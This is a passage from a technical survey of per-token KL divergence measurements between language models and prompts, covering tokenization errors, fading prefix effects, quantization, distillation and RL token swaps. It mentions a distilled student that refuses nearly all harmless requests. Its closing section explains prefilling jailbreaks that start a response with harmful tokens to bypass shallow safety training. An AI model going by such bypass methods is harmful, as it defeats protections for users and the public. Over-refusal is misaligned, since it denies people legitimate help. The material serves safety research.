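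Dividing by entropy can also give trivial differences high scores. If one model gives a token probability 0.999 and the other gives it 0.9999, the divergence is only 0.0014 nats, but the score is 0.16. The distributions P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) score only 0.05, although their divergence is 60 times larger. Requiring a minimum KL divergence would exclude such trivial differences.

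### Spaces, answer stems and broken tokens

Measuring at one position assumes that the model is about to give the answer there. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* how this assumption can fail. They measured the probabilities of fixed answer options in one model at a time, without comparing contexts or models, but the same errors can affect either comparison.

The prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model must then forecast how many out of 100 readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In Qwen3-4B, the most likely first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases, and the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. When the model wrote freely, it typically answered the quoted question first and then gave the forecast.

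Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to one hides the problem, because it always produces a forecast. When a question the reader got right was compared with one the reader got wrong, the first had the higher forecast 49% of the time, averaged over three Qwen3 models, which is no better than chance. When Guo and colleagues began the reply with the stem "Out of 100 such readers, about" and scored the next token, the figure rose to 62%. The stem made the probabilities measure the intended forecast, but the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than a constant 50%.

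A single space can also shift the position where the answer starts. The chat templates for Mistral and Falcon leave out a space before the reply, and both models often predicted the missing space first. When Guo and colleagues supplied it, the next token was a digit. If the space is nearly certain in both contexts being compared, the divergence at that position would be near zero, even if the answers that follow are completely different. If only one template supplies the space, the first position compares a space with a digit, and the divergence can reach several nats even when the answers are the same.

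Putting the space in the options instead doesn't always help. For one set of five rating options, this raised their total probability in Qwen3-4B from 0.00001 to 0.994, but every option then began with the same space token, so the first token didn't distinguish them.

A low total probability is a warning sign, but the scores can still be useful. In another test, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 10⁻⁷ in each Qwen3 model. Comparing the two still ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 66% of the time on one dataset and 86% on another.

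A word with a leading space is usually a different token from the same word without one, as *Say Anything but This* (2026) illustrates with "February". So if one prefix ends in a space and the other doesn't, the same forced text may begin with a different token after each prefix.

A related error arises when the prefix ends inside what would normally be one token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) calls this the prompt boundary problem. Tokenizing the prefix and its continuation together gives a different result from tokenizing them separately. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin", and it assigned the final "g" a probability of only 0.002. In training, "processing" had always appeared as one token, so the separate pieces were evidence that the word was something else.

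In English, ending the prefix after a complete word and without a space usually avoids this. In Chinese, 14–25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers Xu and colleagues tested. When the researchers cut prompts at such places, the models typically gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of its normal probability, and larger models did no better.

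The problem is easy to fix in a teacher-forced comparison because the whole text is known in advance. The researcher can tokenize each complete string, check that the forced text has the same tokens in both, and start scoring at the first token that lies entirely within the forced text.

### What to report

To make a result about tokens interpretable, a study should report:

- **The scored span:** which part of the prompt or reply it covers, any length limit, and whether it includes the first token and the end-of-turn marker.
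- **The start of the span:** the most likely token there in each context, and whether the forced text has identical tokens on both sides.
- **The vocabulary:** whether the sum uses all tokens, a truncated list or a few answer options, and any caps or rescaling. For answer options, the study should also give their total probability before rescaling.
- **The summary:** the sum or mean, together with a measure of the tail, such as the share of the total that comes from the top 5% of positions.
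- **The method of assigning divergence to tokens:** whether a token's figure comes from the places where it occurs or from its term in the vocabulary sum, with the average per occurrence alongside the total.

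## How the effect of a prefix fades along a text

When the same long text follows two different prefixes, the model's predictions usually differ most near the start of the text and then become more similar. Each prefix is still in its context, but every forced token gives the model the same further evidence in both cases about what kind of text it is predicting.

### Shared text as evidence

Suppose a model is predicting the text of a letter that is either formal or casual. At certain points the letter can use a formal or a casual wording, and the formal wording has probability 0.8 in formal letters and 0.4 in casual ones. Given the prompt in context A, the model assigns probability 0.9 to the letter being formal, and given the prompt in context B, it assigns 0.1. The forced letter uses the formal wording every time, and each use doubles the odds of a formal letter in both contexts.

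| Formal wordings so far | Probability of a formal letter in A | In B | KL(P_t‖Q_t) at the next choice, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.00004 |

The odds in A are 81 times the odds in B in every row, so the model still has the information in the prefix. But that information has almost no effect on the probabilities once the outcome is nearly certain in both A and B.

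*Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) traces the idea that shared information brings two forecasters' predictions together to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, and the first general theorem to Blackwell and Dubins in 1962. In the version given in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), forecaster Q's predictions converge to forecaster P's on data drawn from P, provided that every event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P. The theorem therefore covers text sampled from the model in one of the two contexts, but not a reply that a person wrote.

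The condition also applies to infinitely long texts, so it is stricter than it looks. In the earlier example, where each token is an independent choice between two words, either context could produce any finite text. But over an infinite text, the first word's share settles at 0.5 in one context and 0.6 in the other, so the condition fails and the divergence stays at 0.02 nats per token. A prompt telling the model to use a certain word more often might have a similar effect, since the instruction remains relevant however much text the contexts share.

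In ordinary documents, recent text usually determines the prediction. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, compared one model's predictions with longer and shorter contexts. In documents of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases for the model to predict the next token correctly and confidently. They counted only cases where the model got the token right with the full context, which probably favours easy ones. When they required the whole distribution to be within a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.01 nats of the full-context distribution, more of the cases needed nearly the entire context. A distant prefix can therefore still affect the rest of the distribution after it has stopped affecting the top prediction.

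### How forced text hides a lasting difference

If the model writes the letters itself, 90% are formal in context A and 10% in context B. Someone who reads the finished letters finds a gap of 80 percentage points, however long the letters are. But a researcher who feeds in one formal letter and starts scoring after the tenth formal wording finds almost no divergence, because the two prompts differ in how likely they make a formal letter, and the text before that point already shows that this letter is formal.

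Summing from the first token avoids this problem if the letters come from context A. By the chain rule, the average sum for long letters is close to 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76 nats. About 70% of it comes from the first ten choices.

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) compares a language model that has extra information in its context with the same model without it. On text sampled without the information, the two versions made similar predictions. At the start of training, the measured loss was larger on text sampled with the information. Someone who used only text sampled without the information could wrongly conclude that it made little difference to what the model would write.

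### The no-hair study

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, studied how fast the difference between two prompts fades as a model reads the same continuation after each. The study measures this with the prompt offset, which is the difference between the model's internal states in the two contexts, rather than with KL divergence.

The theorem rests on a simple observation about attention. If attention is spread evenly, a prompt of P tokens receives a share P/(P + t) of it from a token t places later. For a 20-token prompt, this share is 50% after 20 tokens and 2% after 980. The prompt can also have an indirect effect, because continuation tokens absorb some of its influence and later tokens read them in turn. Xiang calls this relay, and proves that it slows the decay only by logarithmic factors. For a model with L layers, the offset is at most

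C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t,

where C depends on the model but not on the prompt or the distance. The total variation distance between the two next-token distributions has a limit of the same form.

The proof covers the standard design of current transformers under two conditions. Attention scores must be bounded, which follows from the way these models normalise their internal states. Those states must also stay away from zero before normalisation, since dividing by a very small number would magnify tiny differences. The second condition held when Xiang checked it on sequences with up to 1,024 continuation tokens, though the margin was small in one block of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The proof doesn't cover models in which each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens.

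Unlike the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, this one holds for every continuation, whoever wrote it. But the constant C is very large in trained models. Xiang estimates that the bound becomes informative only when t is far larger than P times at least ten million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a prefix whose effect stays constant over a whole conversation, and the evidence about whether the effect fades in practice comes from the measurements.

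For these, Xiang wrote twenty short scenes, such as "It was raining in Paris today, and I stood at the metro entrance". Each has four variants: one with a single word changed ("snowing" for "raining"), a paraphrase, a rewrite as a news report and a French translation. Xiang put all five versions of each scene before the same sixteen Wikipedia passages, each at least 1,920 tokens long. A second set has 100 pairs of real sentences for each type of change and includes pairs of unrelated sentences.

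The offset fell roughly as a power of the distance, t^(−α). In the deeper layers of trained Pythia models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. Xiang expected a bigger difference between prompts to make the offset larger without changing how fast it fades. The real sentence pairs gave these values of α in the last layer measured in Pythia-160m:

| Change to the prompt | Random weights | Trained model |
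|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| French translation | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The effect of an unrelated sentence fades as fast as that of a single changed word, which supports the prediction. But after training, the type of change matters somewhat. When the distance grows 64-fold, an exponent of 0.70 leaves 5% of the offset and an exponent of 0.59 leaves 9%. The effect of paraphrases also faded more slowly than that of one-word changes in the twenty scenes.

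The explanation from evidence can't account for all of the fading, because the offset also fades in a network with random weights (first column of the table), which has learned nothing about text. The cause there must be mechanical. Xiang tested for the same cause in the trained model by raising the attention scores of prompt tokens to cancel the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equal boost to the start of the continuation lowered it only to 0.53. What the text says also has some effect in trained models. When Xiang shuffled the continuation's sentences, the offset faded more slowly in the deeper layers, perhaps because coherent text gives the model more relevant material to attend to.

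Under the quadratic approximation, KL divergence depends on the square of the offset's size. In the deeper layers of Pythia-160m, that size fell with distance as a power law with an exponent of 0.52–0.57 when the offset wasn't first averaged over continuations. If the output's sensitivity stays the same along the text, doubling the distance would slightly more than halve the divergence, though Xiang didn't measure this. The models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those in the decay measurements had no chat training, so a large chatbot may behave differently.

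### Influence carried by the model's own text

Xiang also let the models write freely after three of the scenes and trained a simple classifier to tell which prompt a short stretch of text had followed. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed word, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 81% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. When the text was forced, the effect of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of one changed word. When the model writes freely, a French prompt makes the first words French and those words keep the rest of the text in French, but a forced English passage prevents this.

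In a conversation, the user's messages partly do the same, because the model doesn't write them. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and sent it eight messages in English. The share of French in its replies fell from 0.90 in the first turn to 0.81–0.87 in later turns, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout.

Older chatbots drifted more from their system prompts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts. Within eight rounds, the copies followed their own prompts significantly less and began to adopt each other's. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, attention to the system prompt stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over the preceding text,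 the prompt's share would decline smoothly as the text grew, so distance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Results for newer models vary widely. In a 50-scenario subset of the long dialogues in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), GPT-5.4 retained 94% of the constraints it was given, Claude Sonnet 4.6 retained 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62%. Adherence can also drop suddenly. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) put two models under pressure to depart from their instructions. The share of runs in which Gemini Flash-Lite scored poorly on adherence rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share never exceeded 21%. All these results come from sampled outputs, where the text changes along with the model's behaviour, so their curves can't be compared directly with the decay along a forced text.

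### Poems under different prompts

*Production and Perception in LLMs* measured fading in a model's predictions instead of its internal states. Llama-3.1-8B wrote poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. The researchers fed the first 100 tokens of each poem back to the model after a reworded request for a poem and after a request to rate one. They compared only the probability of each token in the poem, not full distributions.

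Asking for a rating changed this probability by 0.034 on average, and rewording the request changed it by 0.010. For the rating prompt, the researchers fitted an exponential decay with a residual, where x is the position:

change = 0.0427 · e^(−0.0083x) + 0.0016.

The first term halves every 84 tokens, while the residual represents an effect that never fades. But the fit covers only positions 10 to 100, over which the predicted change falls from 0.041 to 0.020. The residual is therefore extrapolated well beyond the data, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.017. The curve for the reworded request has a larger residual, 0.0058, so the two curves would cross at about token 270. After that, a request to rate the poem would have less effect than a trivial rewording. The paper describes this as possible but includes no test of it.

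The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts' wording. Across twelve pairs of writing and rating prompts, the first term's half-life ranged from about 12 to 77 tokens, and the residual from 0.004 to 0.025. In gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the curves for rating and rewording didn't converge at all. The poems are good evidence that a prompt's effect weakens over the first 100 tokens, but not that it disappears or follows an exponential curve.

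### Differences that persist

In the study of role labels described earlier, Li and colleagues found a difference that hardly faded. They measured what share of the difference between two versions of a message in the first third remained in the last third. In Qwen3.8-27B, this share was 0.99 between the model's own message and an external one, 0.50 between the two external roles, and 0.39 after a change of one ordinary word.

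Nothing in the messages reveals their author, so the text can't override the label. This can't fully explain the result, because it is equally true of the User and System labels, and the difference between those two halved. Qwen3.8-27B seems to keep a specific mark on its own messages. In the 12 models without such a mark, the effect of the model's own role typically persisted slightly less than the effects of the external roles.

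These shares describe internal states, not next-token distributions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which also compares internal states along identical text under two system prompts, warns that a difference in those states doesn't show that the model would act on the prompt. The messages are also short, so a difference that lasts to the end of one could still fade over a thousand tokens.

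A difference can also return after fading. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) compares a student model with a teacher that has extra information in its context, so the two models may differ in their weights as well. The difference between their predictions rose again near the end of the response, around the final answer. This makes sense if the extra information is relevant to the answer but not to the steps before it.

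Differences between two models' predictions can also fade along a shared text. In one example from *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026), the correlation between a teacher's and a student's log probabilities rose from −0.09 early in a response to 0.93 later.

### Averages over long texts

The letters and the two-word choice from above show how a fading effect and a lasting one compare as the scored text grows, counting each choice as one token:

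| Effect of the prefix | Mean over 100 tokens | Mean over 1,000 tokens | Sum over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the expected kind of letter | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 1.8 |
| Shifts every word choice | 0.020 | 0.020 | 20 |

At 100 tokens the two prefixes look about equally strong, but at 1,000 tokens the second looks eleven times stronger. You can't tell from either mean that the first prefix changes the kind of letter in most responses. The sum for the letters stays at about 1.8 nats whatever their length, but scoring many late positions adds noise to it. Over 1,000 tokens, the noise floor estimated earlier for a busy server would raise the sum by about a fifth.

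A low average over a long text is therefore weak evidence that a prefix doesn't matter. In *Prediction with a Short Memory*, Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove a related result about the best possible predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens. Its average KL error relative to a predictor that sees everything is at most I/ℓ, where I is the information that the past gives about the whole future. If I is 10 nats, ignoring everything beyond the last 1,000 tokens adds at most 0.01 nats per token to the average error. The bound holds because a badly predicted token reveals something about the missing past, which improves later predictions.

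Sharan and colleagues see this partly as a warning that a predictor can do well on average while missing the long-range connections that matter most in a story. They suggest evaluating predictions at selected positions instead. If a system prompt sets a rule about refunds, these would be the positions where a reply states whether the customer gets one. A plot of divergence against position would show whether the prompt's effect fades, persists or returns, if the forced text doesn't reveal the decision earlier.

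## Whether a larger divergence means a larger change in behaviour

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps and opens each step with "So" or "Thus". In context A it chooses "So" with probability 0.9, and in context B with probability 0.1. Its other predictions are the same in both contexts, whichever word it has chosen. At the start of each step the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats,

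which comes to about 17.6 nats over the ten steps, with no change of substance. The earlier example, in which the model refuses 99% of the time in one context and 50% in the other, has a divergence of only 0.64 nats.

The large figure is correct. An observer who counts "So" and "Thus" in a response can tell which context it came from 99.9% of the time. KL divergence reflects how well someone could tell two sets of responses apart, whether or not the difference matters. A researcher could bring the divergence to zero by merging the two words into a single vocabulary entry, but would need to know in advance that they are interchangeable.

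The sequence-level divergence can even be smaller when behaviour differs more. Suppose a teacher model refuses 17.5% of harmless requests. A student model words its refusals exactly as the teacher does, but its other answers diverge from the teacher's by 20 nats. If the student refuses at the teacher's rate, KL(student‖teacher) is 0.825 × 20, or 16.5 nats. If it refuses every request, the divergence is only ln(1/0.175), or 1.7 nats.

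In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) observed a failure of this kind when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate Qwen3-8B. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests they used. A student trained to minimise the sequence-level divergence refused nearly all of them, because this objective favours openings after which the two models agree. Students trained to minimise per-token divergences didn't have this problem.

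### Ranking compressed models

*Displacement Is Not Direction* tests how well divergence predicts quality across models. Publishers quantize models, storing their weights at lower precision to save memory, and have released hundreds of quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone. Running a full set of benchmarks on each version takes a lot of compute, so people often use its KL divergence from the original model as a guide to quality instead.

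The study covers 28 quantized versions of that model and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. It measures KL(original‖quantized) on Wikipedia text and compares it with each version's average score on benchmarks that include coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. These are the rank correlations between divergence and score, with the number of versions in brackets:

| Versions compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
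|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| Low divergence | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Higher divergence | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |

A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher divergence always goes with a lower score. The strong overall correlation comes mainly from badly damaged versions. The most compressed Devstral version has a divergence of 3.5 nats and scores 0.09, while the version with the lowest divergence scores 0.70.

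Among versions close to the original, which people usually choose between, the divergence is little help in predicting which scores higher. The Qwen version with the highest score, 0.731, has a divergence of 0.050 nats, while another with a divergence of only 0.008 nats scores 0.724. (The higher-scoring version comes from ByteShape, a company to which all four authors belong.) The study also tried the median, the 99th percentile, longer contexts and measuring divergence only on response tokens, but none of these variants could rank the close versions either.

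This result comes partly from how the study forms its groups, because it sets the boundary at a divergence below which the correlation is no longer statistically significant. However, the study also groups versions by score instead of divergence, and the correlations are again weak, at −0.07 and −0.23, among those that keep at least 99% of the original's score.

A correlation also tends to weaken when the comparison is restricted to a narrow range. The 17 Qwen versions with low divergence all score between 0.707 and 0.731, so chance variation in the benchmarks could hide a real relationship. The 95% interval for their correlation runs from −0.53 to 0.54. There is therefore good evidence that divergence is a poor way to choose between these versions, but a moderate relationship can't be ruled out.

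### How many answers change, and in which direction

To explain the pattern, *Displacement Is Not Direction* separates the number of answers that change from the direction of the change. Let N be the number of questions and V, the volume, the number that only one of the two models answers correctly. Let f, the direction, be the share of those V questions that the quantized model gets right. Then

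new score = original score + V(2f − 1)/N.

The same volume of changes can have different effects on the score. Suppose 100 answers out of 1,000 change between right and wrong. If 50 of the changes are improvements, the score stays the same. If 60 are, it rises by 2 percentage points, and if only 30 are, it falls by 4.

Among the Qwen versions with low divergence, KL has a rank correlation of 0.94 with volume but only −0.14 with direction. For Devstral, the correlations are 0.55 and −0.41, and the second isn't statistically significant. So a larger divergence goes with a larger change in behaviour in the sense that more answers change, but near the original, those changes can be for better or worse.

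Across all versions, including the damaged ones, the correlation between the divergence and the direction of the change in score is −0.70 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. One likely reason is that a model that answers most questions correctly has more right answers to lose than wrong answers to fix, so severe damage lowers its score. The divergence would then predict the score because it reflects the damage.

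Even when measured separately for each prompt, divergence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the typical divergence was only 8–22% higher on a version's failed answers than on its successful ones. The study also compared one Qwen version with each of five others on problems that only one of the pair solved. Choosing the version with the lower divergence on each problem gave the right solution 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Many different programs can do the same job, so departing from the original model's wording often does no harm.

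Another comparison of models predicted failures more successfully. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B, write solutions to mathematics problems and scored each token with the much stronger Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. They averaged the 100 largest disagreements between the two models in each solution. A wrong solution had a higher average than a right one 77% of the time on one benchmark and 85% on another.

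Two features of this test make prediction easier. The second model is much better at mathematics, so departing from it is likely to be a mistake, whereas a lightly quantized model may be as good as the original. The disagreement score is also a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the base model's entropy, so it is high wherever the base model is uncertain, even if the two models agree exactly. The base model's entropy alone ranked the solutions correctly 72% and 82% of the time, so the stronger model added only a few percentage points.

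### The help that moves predictions most

Separating size from direction also matters when one model receives two contexts. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* uses the kind of training described earlier, in which a student model learns from a teacher, a copy of itself whose prompt includes help with the problem.

The study compares five kinds of help. Before training, it rescored the same 1,200 solutions with each kind of help in the prompt and calculated KL(with help‖without help). The full solution produced the largest average divergence in all three sizes of Qwen3. If the help that moves predictions most were also the most useful, it should have produced the best students. These are the students' average scores on three mathematics competitions, in per cent:

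| Help in the teacher's prompt | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Name of a method | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| A way to think about the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Type of problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |

The full solution was best only for the smallest model. For the other two, every other kind of help worked at least slightly better than the full solution, even a hint of about 18 tokens that gave only the problem type.

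The differences are small. The largest gain at 8B, 1.6 points, is about 17 more correct answers out of 1,080. Each score uses the best of eight saved versions of the student for each competition, and most scores come from a single training run. But when the researchers repeated part of the experiment with three random seeds, the type of problem led to higher scores than the full solution in every 4B and 8B run, by an average of 0.96 points at 4B and 0.49 at 8B.

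The study also measured how much each kind of help changed the log probability of solutions that Qwen3-4B had written without help. The average change per token was −0.020 nats for the way of thinking, −0.027 for the type of problem, −0.042 for the method and −0.084 for the full solution. On such text, this average roughly estimates −KL(without help‖with help), so for these four kinds of help, a smaller divergence was associated with a better 4B student. But choosing the help separately for each problem by this measure gave a score of 64.2, below the 64.8 from always supplying the way of thinking.

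Which context has the larger divergence also depends on which positions are scored. Over about 32 tokens from the start of the final answer, the answer-only prompt moved the 1.7B model's predictions 0.10 nats per token less than the full solution did. It moved the 4B and 8B models' predictions more than the full solution did, by 0.04 and 0.18 nats per token respectively. These figures cover only the solutions that reached a marked final answer before the length limit, which were about half of them.

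These results all concern how useful a context is for training. The full solution may still have a larger effect than the other kinds of help on what the teacher itself would write. The experiment shows only that such an effect doesn't necessarily improve the teaching.

### Swapping tokens between models

*Sparse but Critical* gives evidence that divergent positions can matter a great deal, whereas the evidence above suggests that a large divergence may not matter. It compares Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning, changing the tokens at divergent positions and measuring the result. The predictions before and after training barely differ at over 83% of positions with DAPO, and at over 98% with the more constrained SimpleRL.

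To test the remaining positions, the researchers let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with occasional tokens from the trained model:

1. At each position, compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.
2. If it is above a threshold, which was 0.03 nats for SimpleRL, sample the next token from the trained model. Otherwise, sample it from the base model.
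3. Add the token to the text and repeat. After a fixed number of interventions, let the base model finish alone.

They also ran the procedure in reverse, with the trained model writing and the base model supplying tokens. Both directions had a large effect:

| Main model | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
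| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's was therefore enough to match SimpleRL's accuracy, and a similar number of replacements in the other direction removed the gain. These counts leave out cases where both models chose the same token. Including them, SimpleRL supplied 75 tokens per response, or 7.6%.

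More tokens from the trained model don't always give a better result. On the 2025 competition, changing 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, which is higher than the 12.7% SimpleRL scored on its own.

### Why the swaps test a group of positions

The choice of positions matters. When the researchers took tokens from the DAPO model at random positions as a control, accuracy rose much more slowly for the same number of replacements.

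The choice of token matters too. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) also compared base models with versions after reinforcement learning. Inserting the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices differed changed only 1–4% of the tokens and reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. Inserting a random token from the base model's 20 most likely at those positions did no better than leaving the base model alone, and often did worse.

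Both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every token on which they disagreed was bound to make the base model write the trained model's solution word for word. The random tokens and the small number of corrections needed are more informative than this exact match.

The swaps in *Sparse but Critical* have a weaker form of the same problem. With a threshold of zero, the mixture would be the trained model. For a threshold set in KL divergence, the paper proves that the sequence-level divergence KL(mixture‖trained) is at most the threshold multiplied by the average number of positions left to the base model. At 0.03 nats and 1,000 positions, the limit is 30 nats, which is far too high to guarantee similar accuracy. But the true value is probably much lower, since the two models' predictions are almost identical at most of those positions, so the recovery of accuracy isn't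 very surprising.

These experiments show that the swapped positions together cause the difference in accuracy, but not that every swap matters. The accuracy would be the same if five of the 38 swaps redirected the solution and the other 33 only replaced "So" with "Thus".

Accuracy rose gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, and they conclude that the gains build up over many decisions. But the curve is an average over many responses, so it would also rise gradually if a single swap determined whether each response was correct, and that swap came early in some responses and late in others.

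The swaps can't be scored independently either, because the effect of a later swap depends on the earlier ones. Each new token changes the text that both models condition on, so an early swap can create or prevent later disagreements.

The success of the group also does not show that positions with the largest divergence matter most. In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gave extra weight to some tokens according to how much the model's predictions at those positions had just changed. Giving extra weight to tokens with a high KL divergence raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%, while giving it to tokens with a low divergence raised accuracy to 44.9%.

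### Choosing swaps by direction

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares selecting positions by divergence with selecting them by the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's for the token the base model has just chosen. If divergence is the best guide to importance, selecting by divergence should recover the accuracy gain with the fewest swaps.

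If the log ratio is far enough below zero, meaning that training has made the token much less likely, the program replaces the token with one from the trained model. Across several pairs of models, this method reached the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 after replacing about 10% of tokens. Selecting positions by KL divergence took more replacements, and selecting them by entropy took even more.

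Part of the saving is probably mechanical. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The average of the two KL divergences is 0.44 nats whichever token the base model draws, so a rule based on divergence treats both draws alike. But the log ratio is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second, so a rule based on the log ratio can replace only the second.

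"Direction" means something different here than in the study of quantized models. The log ratio shows which model gives a token a higher probability. It doesn't show whether the token leads to a better answer, though the two are related in this case because the training rewarded correct answers. With two system prompts, a positive log ratio would show only that one prompt makes the token more likely.

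### Testing a single position

The opening example assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the model writes the same continuation after "So" as after "Thus". In *Sparse but Critical*, the base-model tokens that lowered accuracy were mostly plausible, and a human reader would often have seen no difference in meaning.

Suppose the model chooses between "So" and "Thus" at just one position, with the same probabilities as before. In either context, it reaches the right answer 60% of the time after "So" and 40% of the time after "Thus". Its accuracy is then 58% in context A and 42% in context B. The divergence is still 1.76 nats at that position and zero everywhere else, as it would be if the two words were interchangeable, so the next-token distributions at that position don't distinguish the harmless change from the harmful one.

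A researcher can separate them by forcing each word in turn, letting the model finish the solution many times and comparing the success rates. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40% at the 5% significance level requires about 95 continuations for each word. Testing two words at each of 38 positions in one response would therefore take about 7,200. The same test works for one model under two prompts, with the most likely token under each prompt as the two alternatives.

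## Use in studies of jailbreaks and safety training

Jailbreaks bypass a model's safety training, and researchers have used per-token divergence to find where in a response that training affects the model. Most of them feed the same request and answer to an aligned model and its base model, so they compare two models in the same context.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, began this line of work with 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each one, and used these answers as forced text for Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and their aligned versions. The KL divergence between each aligned model and its base model, with the aligned model's distribution first, was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call safety training "shallow"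 if it mainly changes a model's predictions for those first tokens.

An extreme case shows why this would matter. Suppose a base model opens with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30% of the time, and always gives a harmful answer after "Sure". Training cuts the probability of "Sure" to 0.1% and changes nothing else. The divergence is 1.2 nats at the first token and zero at every later token. The trained model almost never gives a harmful answer on its own, but it still always gives one if someone else starts its response with "Sure".

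### Supplying the opening

To test how much the opening matters, Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a response and let the model write the rest. This compares one model in two contexts, with and without the opening, using sampled outputs. The aligned models nearly always opened their refusals in the same few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the base models received such an opening, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated far fewer of their responses harmful:

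| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Conversely, starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the share of harmful responses from 0% without an attack to 42%, and starting them with the first 40 tokens raised it to 57%.

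The argument for shallow alignment combines these results with the divergence measurements:

1. On harmful answers, the aligned and base models' predictions differ mainly at the first few tokens.
2. Where their predictions are similar, safety training has had little effect.
3. The opening largely determines whether the rest of the response is harmful.
4. Safety therefore depends on a few tokens, and training that reaches further into the response would make a model harder to jailbreak.

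### Does a low divergence mean no protection?

The measurements support the claim that the two models differ most at the start of an answer. But divergence also declines along mathematical solutions and ordinary passages, because the shared text gradually makes the next token more predictable. A study therefore needs harmless answers as a control, to show how much of the decline is specific to harmful ones.

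Similar predictions are weaker evidence that protection is absent. Qi and colleagues describe the early tokens as using up most of a KL "budget", but a budget for whole responses would have to be measured on text the aligned model generates itself, which here would mostly be refusals. The later tokens can show only that the aligned model's next-token predictions resemble the base model's once this much of a harmful answer is already in place.

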